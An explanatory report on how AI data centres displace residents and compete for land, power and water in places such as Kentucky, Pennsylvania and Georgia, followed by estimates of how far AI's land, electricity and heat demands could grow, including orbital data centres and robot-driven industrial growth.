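In March 2026, residents of Meadowland Village in Kentucky received a letter from their landlord giving them three months to leave, according to LEX 18's *Meadowland Village residents have 3 months to move*. The developer offered each of them up to $20,000 for approved moving costs, an offer that later rose to $50,000. In May the county approved zoning for the data centre project, which covers more than 2,000 acres, according to WCPO's *'I'm being ran out of Mason County'*. A lawsuit over the zoning then left the deadline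 uncertain until October, when the landlord ended the leases. LEX 18 now names the company as Meta and expects construction to begin within three years, so residents may have to leave long before it starts.

The money may not cover a move, and some residents still owe money on their trailers. Many own their trailers, but Mason County allows mobile homes only on plots of at least five acres on farmland, or one to two acres in rural residential zones. Roger Purcell, a resident with kidney disease, told LEX 18 that other parks nearby could not take even half of the trailers. Jason Giles, who chairs a local coalition on homelessness, expects about a third of the residents to have serious trouble finding housing.

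Valley View Estates, a mobile home park in Archbald, Pennsylvania, has been under threat for longer. Its owner agreed to sell to a developer, and the thirteen families received notice in July 2025. State law requires landlords to tell tenants within 30 days of signing such an agreement, but Columbia Scanner (2025) reported that the letter came nearly two months after the signing. Egan McCarthy (2026) reported in *Six data center campuses are planned for just one Pa. borough* that the families expected to be evicted on 15 April 2026. One resident, Sharon Williams, is a home health aide who earns $17.50 an hour and pays $390 a month for her plot. She can't afford a more expensive home but doesn't qualify for federal rent support. The county's public housing was about 98% full, and the wait on lists still open could be one to five years.

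The eviction date passed without settling whether the residents would have to leave. In January, WVIA (2026) had described the park as part of the site for Project Gravity, a planned campus of seven buildings. WVIA's *Archbald residents* (2026) reported that a campaigner at an open house in October asked whether the residents would be evicted. An executive of the developer, Corscale, replied that the company did not "currently" have the park under contract. That answer does not rule out a later purchase.

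The families could also lose their homes to a project that never opens. Four of the five developers active in Archbald in March 2026 had no record of completing or operating a data centre, according to DeSmog's *Data Centers Are Poised to Engulf a Pennsylvania Town* (2026).

### Owners in the path of a power line

People who own their land can usually refuse to sell it to a data centre company, but they may not be able to refuse a utility. Georgia Power, Georgia's largest utility, plans a 35-mile high-voltage line south-west of Atlanta. The line would be built from early 2027 to mid-2028 and affect more than 330 private properties, according to WSB-TV's *New Georgia Power lines could affect hundreds of properties*. WSB-TV counts 21 affected homes, while Hong (2026), in *‘My childhood home is being taken’*, writes that the company would have to level nearly 30.

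Georgia Power estimates that 70 to 80% of the line's electricity will help serve data centres, according to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home*, but the company's spokespeople deny that the line is a data centre project. One argued in The Macon Melody's *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines* that the company has a duty to serve every customer, whether a household or a data centre.

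The company can buy a whole property or only an easement, a permanent right to use part of it even after the owner sells. It asked Rachael Maszk's family for an easement over about a third of their two acres, including the woods that made them choose the house. They are trying to persuade the company to buy the whole property instead, according to AJC's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026).

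If talks fail, Georgia Power can use eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use in return for compensation. It told Hong that it had used it five times in the past year, never for a home, and that fewer than 1% of its land deals end this way. It also said its offers start at 125% of a property's appraised value.

Owners who sold without a forced purchase may still have been unwilling to sell. Suppose a house has a market value of $300,000, but the family would not willingly sell for less than $450,000. An ordinary buyer would have to pay $450,000 or go elsewhere. A utility that can force a sale can offer $375,000, and the family knows that if it refuses, a court might award only about $300,000 and it would have legal fees to pay. The family will probably sign, and the utility can then report a negotiated sale. Ansley Brown, whose video about her mother's house drew millions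 of views, said that her family had no choice. Her mother has since reached an agreement with the company on undisclosed terms.

In Grant County, Washington, nine landowners went to court over a planned power line to Quincy, a town with dozens of data centre buildings. The most disputed stretch crosses 112 parcels, including 34 homes. Kim reports in *WA utility can take land for data center power lines, judge rules* that a judge allowed the public utility district to take the land it needed even if it had broken the state's rules on negotiation and appraisal. The owners have appealed, and a jury may still decide how much compensation they should receive.

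The utility district generally offers 25% of the land's value for an easement beside a road and 40% for one across open country. It offered one family $2,415 for about a third of an acre of front lawn. The district had considered two routes that would each affect fewer than ten homes, but it said the permits for those routes would take longer. Finishing sooner could earn it hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars a month.

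### Noise, dust and felled trees

In Southaven, Mississippi, SpaceX is reportedly trying to buy 418 homes near a power station that supplies its AI computing complex, Colossus II. Residents have sued over the noise of the station's gas turbines, which one resident compared to an aeroplane over his house. According to TechRadar's *SpaceX is snapping up hundreds of homes*, owners must withdraw from the lawsuit to qualify for an offer, so those who accept also give up a claim for damages. Some owners have accepted, and others are still fighting.

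SpaceX rejects the complaints and says it has put up sound barriers and reduced the turbines' output. The mayor says the city's monitoring has never found noise above the legal limit of 70 decibels. But some specialists warn that long exposure to about 50 decibels, which is below that limit, can harm health.

An elderly couple in Alabama must decide whether to leave the house where they have lived for 43 years. The developer QTS is clearing hundreds of acres of forest behind it for a $14.5 billion data centre and has offered to buy them out. The wife is blind and spends her days on the porch with an app that identifies birds by their song. Her husband says in Marketplace's *Alabama residents weigh fighting or fleeing new data center* that she can no longer hear the birds. The new mayor asked QTS to stop work and meet him, but the company kept working and postponed the meeting.

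Elsewhere in Alabama, 85-year-old Linda Hall expects industry to displace her for the second time. A plastics company bought her property forty years ago, and her present house in Lowndes County is less than 100 yards from a proposed data centre. The county has no zoning laws and so no noise limit. The developer has promised to keep noise below 55 decibels, a level that can still disturb sleep, according to Marketplace's *Wary of data center health impacts, some rural Alabamians are fighting back* (2026).

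In West Virginia, the company Nscale has made a more generous offer to the owners of 53 houses beside its building site near Point Pleasant. It offers to pay the highest of three valuations plus a premium, and to cover the closing costs. Ten owners had signed by the time Ross reported on the scheme in *Time to sell?*. Nobody has to sell, and Nscale does not plan to demolish the houses. But neighbours had already complained of dust, and muddy water from the site had entered at least five homes, which made staying less attractive.

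### Competition for land and grid connections

Data centres can also make it harder for people to find a home, even where they displace no one, by raising land prices. Land in Prince William County, Virginia, more than doubled in value after developers proposed 37 data centres there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). In Archbald, the buyers of the Project Gravity site paid more than $12 million for 186 acres, or about $65,000 an acre, which few farmers could match. Such prices benefit landowners but hurt people who hope to buy land for a house or a farm. However, these prices are for a few sites with good power connections and don't show that data centres have made housing more expensive across a region.

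Data centres are also replacing farmland. In January 2026, the company behind a data centre at Bessemer, Alabama, planned to ask the city to rezone nearly 900 more acres of farmland for industry, according to EnviroLink Network's *Alabama’s $14.5 billion data center project seeks to convert additional 900 acres* (2026). Alison Davis, an agricultural economist at the University of Kentucky, told WVXU that restoring a data centre site to its earlier use generally requires expensive environmental work.

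Grid capacity can be scarce even where land is available. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders in three west London boroughs that large schemes might wait until 2035 for an electricity connection, partly because data centres had reserved so much capacity. Network companies later found ways to connect many schemes sooner. In December 2025 a London Assembly committee described the delays as temporary but warned that growing demand could hold up housing again.

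Ireland restricted the data centres instead. Its grid operator largely stopped offering them new connections around Dublin, and in December 2025 the energy regulator set conditions for lifting the restriction. A new data centre must now provide enough generation or storage to match its own demand. Data centres can delay housing, as they did in London, but officials in both cities could change who received power and on what terms.

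### Electricity bills

Data centres can raise or lower household bills, depending on how much new equipment they need and who pays for it. Suppose a million households share a grid's fixed costs of $100 million a year, so each pays $100. If data centres join without needing new equipment and cover half of the cost, each household pays $50. If they need new lines and power stations that add $150 million a year, and still cover half of the total, each household pays $125.

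The larger bill is closer to recent experience in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania. Its customers pay power stations to be available when demand is high. The grid's independent market monitor estimated that existing and forecast data centres accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion in these payments for the year from June 2025. But these payments are only one part of a bill, and the estimate includes data centres that may never open.

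In Archbald's region, the utility PPL proposed raising household prices by 7%, its fourth increase in two years. The same plan would have cut rates for data centres, according to Egan McCarthy. That explains why customers were angry, but it doesn't show how much of the increase data centres caused.

National figures are more favourable to the industry. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, probably because more sales shared the fixed costs. Georgia Power expects the same effect, and told Hong that higher charges for large customers would save each household about $102 a year from 2029. The company's forecast depends on data centres using and paying for most of the nearly 10,000 megawatts of new generation, and if they don't, someone else will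 have to cover the cost.

### How many households have moved

There appears to be no national or worldwide count of households that data centres have displaced. The reported cases are at very different stages:

| Place | Homes or households | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Meadowland Village, Kentucky | About two dozen residents | Must leave by 29 January 2027 |
| Valley View Estates, Pennsylvania | 13 families | Eviction date passed; sale uncertain |
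| Georgia Power line | 21 to nearly 30 homes | Negotiations almost complete; work due to start in 2027 |
| Grant County, Washington | 34 homes on the route | Court allowed the taking; owners have appealed |
| Southaven, Mississippi | 418 homes | Some owners have accepted offers |
| Point Pleasant, West Virginia | 53 homes | Ten owners have signed |

Adding up these figures would not give the number of displaced households. A family in Grant County may lose a strip of lawn, while one at Meadowland Village loses its home, and most owners in Southaven and Point Pleasant may stay. Local newspapers report the most striking cases, so their coverage is a poor basis for estimating how often a data centre displaces anyone.

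The clearest report of people who have already left comes from Marcellus Drilling News, a website that supports the gas industry. In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, landowners joined together to sell to a data centre developer. *Residents in NEPA Town Sell to Data Centers, Get Rich, & Move* (2026) reports that people were moving away and boarding up their homes in June 2026. It would be misleading to group residents who leave after selling for a fortune with tenants who had no say in the sale.

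### What developers offer in return

Developers reply that they bring far more money than they take away. Corscale expects its Archbald campus to pay $20 million a year in taxes, 60% of it to the local school district, and to employ 300 to 325 people. In Lowndes County, where nearly one in three people live in poverty, the proposed data centre would nearly quadruple the school budget and triple the county budget. The developer says this could pay for water and sewage systems that residents badly need. Prince William County received nearly $300 million from data centres in 2024. These are large benefits for places with few other sources of revenue.

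Tax breaks can cancel out the economic benefits of data centres. Georgia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on equipment, and Hong reports that a University of Georgia institute projected a net loss to the state of nearly $574 million from the policy. Corscale says it has not asked for any tax abatement in Archbald. Davis says most data centres' economic effects "aren't huge", but she thinks a project that pays its full taxes and its own infrastructure costs could be a huge benefit to Mason County.

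The money also may not reach the people who lose their homes, since a family that has had to leave the district benefits little from its better schools. Compensating these people would cost little relative to the size of the projects. If Corscale's campus displaced all thirteen families at Valley View Estates, paying each family $100,000 would cost $1.3 million, about 24 days of the taxes the company expects to pay. At Meadowland Village, paying each of 25 residents $50,000 would cost $1.25 million, less than 5% of what the Huddleston family refused for half its farm. Displaced tenants are short of money more because their legal position is weak than because developers can't afford to pay them.

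Across the industry as a whole, data centres take up little land and most owners sell by choice, as developers also point out. But the effect on a single town can be large. The six campuses planned for Archbald would cover 14% of the town. And when a mobile home park is sold, only its owner has chosen the sale, not the residents.

Their reply on water is stronger, provided they build the cooling systems they promise. Corscale expects to use 7,500 gallons a day because its closed-loop system would recirculate the same fluid. The opponents' group Stop Archbald Data Centers gives a projection of 91,000 gallons a day for the site, based on evaporative cooling. An average American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so the two estimates equal the use of about 25 and 300 homes. QTS also says that a campus in Texas will use no water for cooling once it is running (BIC Magazine, *QTS and Lancium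 announce data center campus in Hall County, Texas*).

These are forecasts, and measured water use at some existing sites is much higher. City records show that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 355 million gallons in 2021, nearly a million a day and more than a quarter of the city's water. A closed-loop design can avoid most of that water use, but it often needs more electricity. A figure from one campus, whether forecast or measured, is not a reliable guide to data centres in general.

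### Whose refusal counts

Most of these cases begin with a high offer, as in Barnett's model, but the law determines who can refuse it. The owners of the Huddleston farm were able to turn down a data centre company, but they might not be able to stop a utility from taking a strip of the land that it needed for a power line.

Law can also stop people from selling. More than 100 owners in Prince William County had agreed to sell their land for the 37 data centres. The project stopped in April 2026 after a court ruled that the county had not given proper notice of its zoning vote. QTS dropped its appeal on 2 July. The developers still had money and willing sellers, but they could not build without valid permission.

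Officials often side with the developer. In Mason County, Kentucky, officials approached at least seven residents and encouraged them to sell, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentucky county wants residents to sell their land*. The head of the county government told WVXU that tobacco no longer supports families and that the county needs new revenue. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that governments favour whoever they depend on for taxes. But those governments also depend on voters. In the Alabama city where QTS is building, the mayor who had signed a non-disclosure agreement lost his office, but the project has not stopped.

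Today's buyers also differ from Barnett's because they want particular sites, usually near large power lines, rather than land in general. Someone who sells at a good price can normally find another home a few miles away. Moving nearby is already harder for tenants like Sharon Williams, who can afford few of the homes there even without a worldwide shortage of land.

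## How much land, power and heat AI could take

Today's data centre developers want particular sites, but some of the people who build AI expect the industry to spread much further. In July 2025 the podcaster Theo Von interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Lichtenberg (2025) covered in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. Grist quotes Altman's guess that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time". The Daily Grail's *Future Slop* presents this as a need to tile the entire Earth, but in the longer passage on the same page, Altman said twice that he didn't know, because companies might build data centres in space instead, and he gave no area or date.

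Between 2016 and 2019, the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left the company. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he thought it pretty likely that solar panels and data centres would cover the whole surface of the Earth. He also imagined the first AGI systems as huge data centres using as much energy as 10 million homes. The largest data centre now under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million homes, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

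Neither man offered a calculation. Grist adds that such growth is not inevitable, because it depends on companies choosing to spend enormous sums. Rough estimates are easy to make, and they show how far the industry is from covering the Earth and how long it would have to keep growing to do so.

### Electricity use so far

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for a little under 2%.

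The International Energy Agency's central projection is that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency's later World Energy Outlook puts the figure at 1,000 TWh, with AI sites responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres is growing faster than the total and rose by 50% in 2025.

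A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while the largest AI sites draw well over 100. By the IEA's conversion, a site that uses as much electricity as 2 million homes draws about 2,000 MW, or 2 gigawatts (GW). The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres by satellite. Their combined capacity was about 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete, an average of more than 500 MW each.

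The world's data centres have a total capacity of about 120 GW, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Their consumption in 2025 averaged 55 GW. Part of the gap exists because companies install servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

### From electricity to land

The buildings themselves take up little land. If a data centre ran on sunlight, nearly all of its site would be solar panels. Casey Handmer, a physicist who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, worked through an example in a 2025 interview with Patel, in *China is killing the US on energy*. He started from a data centre that draws a steady 1 MW in Texas:

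1. Panels there produce about a quarter of their peak output on average, so 1 MW of steady power takes 4 MW of panels, or about four acres.
2. The chips are so expensive that their owner wants them running 99.99% of the time, even in a cloudy winter. That takes about two and a half times as many panels, or ten acres.
3. Batteries that hold about a day's electricity cover the nights.

Ten acres per megawatt is about 25 watts per square metre of land. This is optimistic, because 1 MW of panels fits on an acre only if there is almost no space between the rows. Handmer had earlier allowed 20 acres per megawatt, or about 12 watts per square metre. Backup generators would reduce the area. Patel cited an estimate that a site could manage with 60% fewer panels if diesel or something similar supplied a tenth of the power in winter.

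The table converts electricity into land area at a round 10 watts per square metre, which allows for gaps, roads and bad weather.

| Electricity use | Average power | Land under panels | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 (485 TWh) | 55 GW | 5,500 km² | 0.004% |
| Data centres in 2030 (950 TWh) | 108 GW | 11,000 km² | 0.007% |
| The whole world in 2025 (28,600 TWh) | 3,300 GW | 330,000 km² | 0.2% |
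| Enough to fill a tenth of the land | 150,000 GW | 15 million km² | 10% |

The first area is slightly larger than the land area of Delaware, and the second is about the size of Jamaica. Even the third is smaller than the 93 million acres (376,000 square kilometres) of cropland that once fed America's horses and mules. Solar panels on that cropland could generate more electricity than the world uses today. A tenth of the world's land, by contrast, is about as large as all the cropland on Earth.

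Data centres take up less land than this in practice, because most of their electricity does not come from solar power. The IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal about half of the supply for China's AI data centres, TRT Haber reported. By August 2026 developers in the United States had proposed about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to data centres, although Handmer predicted that most data centres breaking ground by 2027 would run mostly on solar power.

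### How long growth would take to fill a tenth of the land

Growing from 5,500 square kilometres to 15 million is about a 2,700-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in electricity use | Doubling time | Years to fill a tenth of the land |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (the IEA's 950 TWh projection for 2030) | 5.2 years | 59 |
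| 17% (all data centres in 2025) | 4.4 years | 50 |
| 50% (AI-focused data centres in 2025) | 1.7 years | 19 |
| 100% | 1 year | 11 |

Each row assumes that a growth rate continues until the end, so none of them is a forecast. The industry has had these rates for a year or expects them for five, except for the rate in the last row, which is hypothetical. At 17% a year, companies would have to cover an area the size of Saudi Arabia in the final year alone. If electricity use doubled every year, they would have to cover 7.5 million square kilometres in the final year, nearly the size of Australia.

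The chips would also cost far more than today's economy could pay. Patel guessed that the chips for a 5 GW data centre would cost $250 billion, or $50 per watt. At that price, chips for 150,000 GW would cost $7,500 trillion, more than 60 times what the world now produces in a year. Chips may become much cheaper and the economy much larger, especially if robots can build factories and power stations without human labour. Without such changes, AI's growth would stop long before the land ran out.

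If data centres' electricity use grew by 17% a year, it would match the whole world's current use in about 26 years, and the solar panels needed to supply it would still fit on 0.2% of the land. Computing is therefore unlikely to cause a worldwide land shortage before the 2050s unless growth speeds up a great deal. If growth then continued at the same rate, the panels would cover 10% of the land after about another 24 years.

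### What AI could pay for an acre

Data centres could raise land prices well before they used up much land, because land is a small part of their cost. In Handmer's example, a 5 GW site needs 50,000 acres, which he thought would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in Texas. The chips would cost $250 billion, or $5 million an acre. Even if the developer had to pay $100,000 an acre, the land would cost $5 billion, about 2% of the cost of the chips.

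Similarly, Handmer and Patel put electricity at about a tenth of the cost of serving an AI customer, so a company could pay twice the usual price for power and its total costs would rise by only about 10%. Handmer said that large technology companies care about whether they can get power, and hardly at all about its price. He contrasted them with a pensioner in Pennsylvania who has to heat her house.

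These figures are a plausible budget for Barnett's bidders, but they do not show that anyone will spend it on farms. A developer with a choice of sites has no reason to pay $100,000 for an acre of farmland when desert costs a fraction of that. The price would matter to farmers and tenants only once cheaper land had run out, or where a power line or gas pipeline made their land unusually convenient.

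How much work AI could do on an acre is far less certain. An acre of Handmer's panels powers about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He treated one chip as roughly equal to one human mind and concluded that an acre could support 1,000 minds, but by his own numbers it would support 100. Restrepo's upper figure for a person's computing power, 10^18 operations a second, is about 1,000 times what an H100 can do. At that figure, an acre of panels would power only a tenth of a mind, while an acre of crops could feed one or two people. Whether AI workers need less land than human ones depends on how much computing power matches a brain, for which estimates vary by a factor of a thousand, and on how much more efficient chips become.

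### Heat from power stations and solar panels

Nuclear power would ease the shortage of land. The Palo Verde station in Arizona occupies about 4,000 acres and can generate nearly 4,000 MW, so it needs about a tenth of the land Handmer allows for solar power. But all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and a nuclear station adds heat that the Earth's surface would not otherwise have received. The same would be true of fusion, which Altman described to Von as a "pretty limitless" source of power. A typical nuclear plant also turns only about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest at the plant, so each watt that reaches the chips adds about three watts of heat.

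In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that heat will become the main limit on AI's growth in the coming decades. They warn that the climate could change abruptly once the Earth can't shed heat fast enough, but they give no figure for that limit.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, according to the usual central estimate. By this rough calculation, 1°C of warming takes about 1.3 watts per square metre, or roughly 680,000 GW over the whole Earth. Data centres now use 55 GW. Their heat can warm the air around a site, but its effect on the global climate is too small to measure.

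Solar panels can add heat because they absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu overlook this when they call solar power "thermodynamically safe" on the grounds that the sunlight would have reached the ground anyway and mostly turned into heat there. Pale desert sand reflects perhaps 35% of the light that falls on it, and dark panels reflect much less. If a solar farm, including the gaps between its rows, reflects 25%, and the desert receives an average of 250 watts per square metre, each square metre absorbs an extra 25 watts while producing 10 watts of electricity. That is 2.5 watts of added heat for each watt of power, not much better than a nuclear plant.

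The table applies these assumptions to the 150,000 GW that would fill a tenth of the land with panels.

| Source of 150,000 GW | Heat added | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 450,000 GW | about 0.7°C |
| Panels on pale desert | 375,000 GW | about 0.6°C |
| Panels on ground or water as dark as they are | close to zero | close to zero |

The figure for desert is probably somewhat high, because the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway. A darker desert also heats the air above it and could shift winds and rain, local effects that a global average doesn't show. Still, heat and land would become serious problems at about the same scale, after 11 or 12 doublings. Two more doublings of nuclear power would raise the warming above 2.5°C. This is the kind of damage Christiano meant when he suggested that waste heat from industry could wreck the climate.

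Carbon dioxide from burning fuel matters far more at today's scale, because it stays in the air for centuries and traps much more heat than the fire gave off. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

### More efficient chips, deserts and the sea

Better technology has recently cut the energy each AI task needs by at least 90% a year, according to the IEA. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query, that would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If each task needed a tenth as much energy as the year before, those sites must have done the equivalent of about 15 times as many tasks. Part of the increase came from heavier work, such as making videos or running AI agents,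 which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

Efficiency can't improve forever. Landauer's principle, which Zhu and Zhu cite, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses hundreds of millions of times as much for each operation, although one operation involves many bits. Efficiency could therefore still improve enormously, but that would not necessarily save land. When an acre of panels can power more useful work, it becomes more valuable to an AI company, which can then offer more for it. Greater efficiency reduces the demand for land only if people eventually run out of uses for AI that are worth paying for.

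Building in deserts would keep panels away from most homes and farms. Handmer points out that a solar data centre needs no grid connection, only an optical cable, so it can sit in a part of Texas where nobody would want to live. It can also use sloping ground and several separate plots. The federal government owns most of Nevada's roughly 70 million acres. On Handmer's ratio, covering the whole state with panels could supply about twice as much electricity as the world uses today, though he says he would never propose that. He sees permits as the bigger obstacle. Environmental reviews exist partly because people and animals live in deserts, but Handmer complains that one can take four years even for a site between a rocket test stand and a chemical plant.

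The sea has more than twice the area of the land and plenty of cold water. Dark water absorbs about as much sunlight as solar panels do, so floating panels would add little heat, but salt, storms and long cables would make them more expensive than panels on land. Even if companies overcame these problems, using the whole ocean as well as the land would allow fewer than two extra doublings. If demand kept growing at 17% a year, that would postpone a shortage by about eight years.

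### Data centres in orbit

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, believes AI must leave the Earth to keep growing. In February 2026 he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 30 to 36 months, or between August 2028 and February 2029 (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). He also said that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity each year than the total on Earth.

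He argues that solar panels in orbit are five times as effective as on the ground and can be lighter, since they don't have to withstand weather. He also says that utilities can't build power plants fast enough for AI and that land for very large solar farms is limited. His plan would take about 10,000 launches a year, or more than one an hour. SpaceX's record is 165, set in 2025. The company has asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres.

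Musk considers cooling less of a problem in space, while Zhu and Zhu stress that a vacuum is a good insulator. Heat can leave a satellite only as radiation, and they expect large sites to need radiators that cover several square kilometres. As a rough check, a flat surface at 27°C radiates about 900 watts per square metre, counting both faces, so 1 GW of computing would need a little over one square kilometre of radiator. That is a huge area, but smaller than the roughly three square kilometres of solar panels needed to power it.

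Launch prices are a greater difficulty. Grist gives one estimate of around $1,500 a kilogram. If a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it uses, including its panels, radiators and chips, launching 1 MW costs $30 million. Handmer would power the same computing on the ground with 10 MW of panels, which cost about $10 million at the usual American price. Leaving aside batteries on the ground and repairs in orbit, a company would save $20 million by staying on Earth, so it could pay up to $2 million for each of the ten acres and be no worse off.

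Cheap access to space could in theory cap what AI companies would pay for land, but a cap of $2 million an acre would protect hardly any farms or mobile home parks. Computing in orbit would cost the same as computing on land if launches fell to $500 a kilogram, and below that price companies would have little reason to bid for land. If satellites weighed twice as much as assumed, launches would have to cost half as much for the costs to match.

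Altman, who had raised the idea of data centres in space with Von, called it "ridiculous" under current conditions at a summit in Delhi in 2026. heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that he cited launch costs and the difficulty of repairing chips in orbit, since they still fail very often. He thinks orbital data centres may pay off eventually, but not this decade. Altman competes with Musk, so he has an interest in doubting the plan, but the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that he had also considered buying a rocket company for this purpose.

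Google is between the two. It plans to launch two test satellites with the imaging company Planet in early 2027, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects data centres in space to become fairly normal in "a decade or so", according to Fortune. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, is more doubtful and notes that racks of servers are heavy.

Engineers and economists who spoke to Grist were cautious too. Ali Hajimiri of Caltech, who sought a patent for a space-based computing system in 2016, expects such systems to process data relatively slowly. Radiation would damage the chips, and companies could hardly replace them with better ones. The economist Matthew Weinzierl sees early uses in processing satellite data and in national security. So far, the industry has only run experiments. The start-up Starcloud put a satellite with AI hardware into orbit in late 2025, and a miniature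 data centre that another company sent to the Moon stopped working after its lander tipped over.

Companies may also put data centres in space to avoid conflict with neighbours. Michelle Hanlon, a space lawyer, told Grist that American firms would do well to move before Congress decides to regulate orbital data centres. Building in orbit would spare people near potential sites on Earth, although a million satellites would affect others, such as astronomers.

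### Why demand could fall short

Developers have announced far more data centres than they are likely to build. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, the planned capacity far exceeds what the grids can support, and the IEA says companies won't build all of it. When the agency checked by satellite, only about a fifth of the American projects that would generate their own power from gas on site had begun clearing land or building. A shortage of the memory that AI chips need will probably last at least until the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and Handmer said customers had already claimed almost every turbine due before about 2030.

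Money could run out before any of these. Large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects another 75% increase in 2026. They can no longer pay for everything from profits. Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft issued $121 billion in bonds in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020, according to Fortune. If customers want less AI than investors hope, lenders will stop funding new sites and some existing ones may stand half empty.

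Investors do not seem to expect AI to transform the energy industry as a whole. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found closer links to AI among makers of turbines and electrical equipment, but no general rise in energy companies' shares. It also estimated that if AI made the whole economy grow faster, world energy demand in 2035 would be only 1 to 4% higher, partly because most of the extra growth would come from services that need little energy.

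That estimate assumes AI will raise productivity task by task, as earlier software did, and doesn't cover full automation, which might make the economy grow many times faster. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once manufacturers have had time to expand. Most of today's bottlenecks are shortages of equipment, skilled workers and permits. Robots that could do construction and factory work would relieve the first two, leaving permits as the main thing that could still slow the industry.

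## Whether robots can replace human labour, and what has happened so far

AI infrastructure could spread much faster if robots could build it and build more robots. Machines that could do this without human labour, from the mine to the finished robot, would be self-replicating capital. Barnett's ever-growing AI workforce, Alexander's steel loop and the robot economy of *AI 2027* all depend on something like this. No such machines exist yet. The most discussed signs of AI's effect on jobs are in office work.

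### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe how physical production could take off once AI can do all mental work. Their essay for the research group Forethought has three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. It might talk a novice through wiring a substation, for example. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
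2. Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology, robots and their factories could then double in number about once a year.
3. Machines become much smaller and eventually build things atom by atom, which could cut the doubling time to weeks or days.

The last stage is the most speculative. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for an industry that doubles every week. Living things show that such fast copying is physically possible. Fruit flies, as a reader of the essay noted, can double their biomass every one to three days. But an industry would also have to make things that fruit flies don't, such as computer chips, and nobody has built a machine that can assemble ordinary products atom by atom.

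The yearly doubling has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, replaces the workers with robots and chips, then uses a method of the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast such an economy could grow at most. Physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. Davidson and Hadshar credit him with one of their methods, so his result does not independently confirm the Forethought estimate.

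A simplified example shows why growth could be so fast. Suppose $100 billion of machines, including robots, can produce another $100 billion of machines in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock doubles in a year. If they reinvest half and people consume the rest, it grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months, the same figure Binder gives for that case. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest on replacing old equipment, and building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them.

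Binder does not expect yearly doubling to begin as soon as AGI arrives. In his model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce at the start. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Investors would compete for builders and machinery, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and factories might hire more people during the boom.

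The cost of robots is unlikely to prevent such a boom. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. This assumes that the robot does as much work per hour as a person, works 24 hours a day and costs nothing to run. Even if it only replaced someone on a 40-hour week, it would pay for itself in 25 weeks.

### Scarce parts, minerals and permits

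Binder argues that minerals would not stop the expansion, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if mining costs rose tenfold, they would be less than a tenth of the total. He expects cheap oil to run short, and thinks an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion*, a longer version of the calculation, replied that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but it is important in electronics. Mining's small share of output is therefore weaker evidence about a metal that is hard to replace than about minerals in general.

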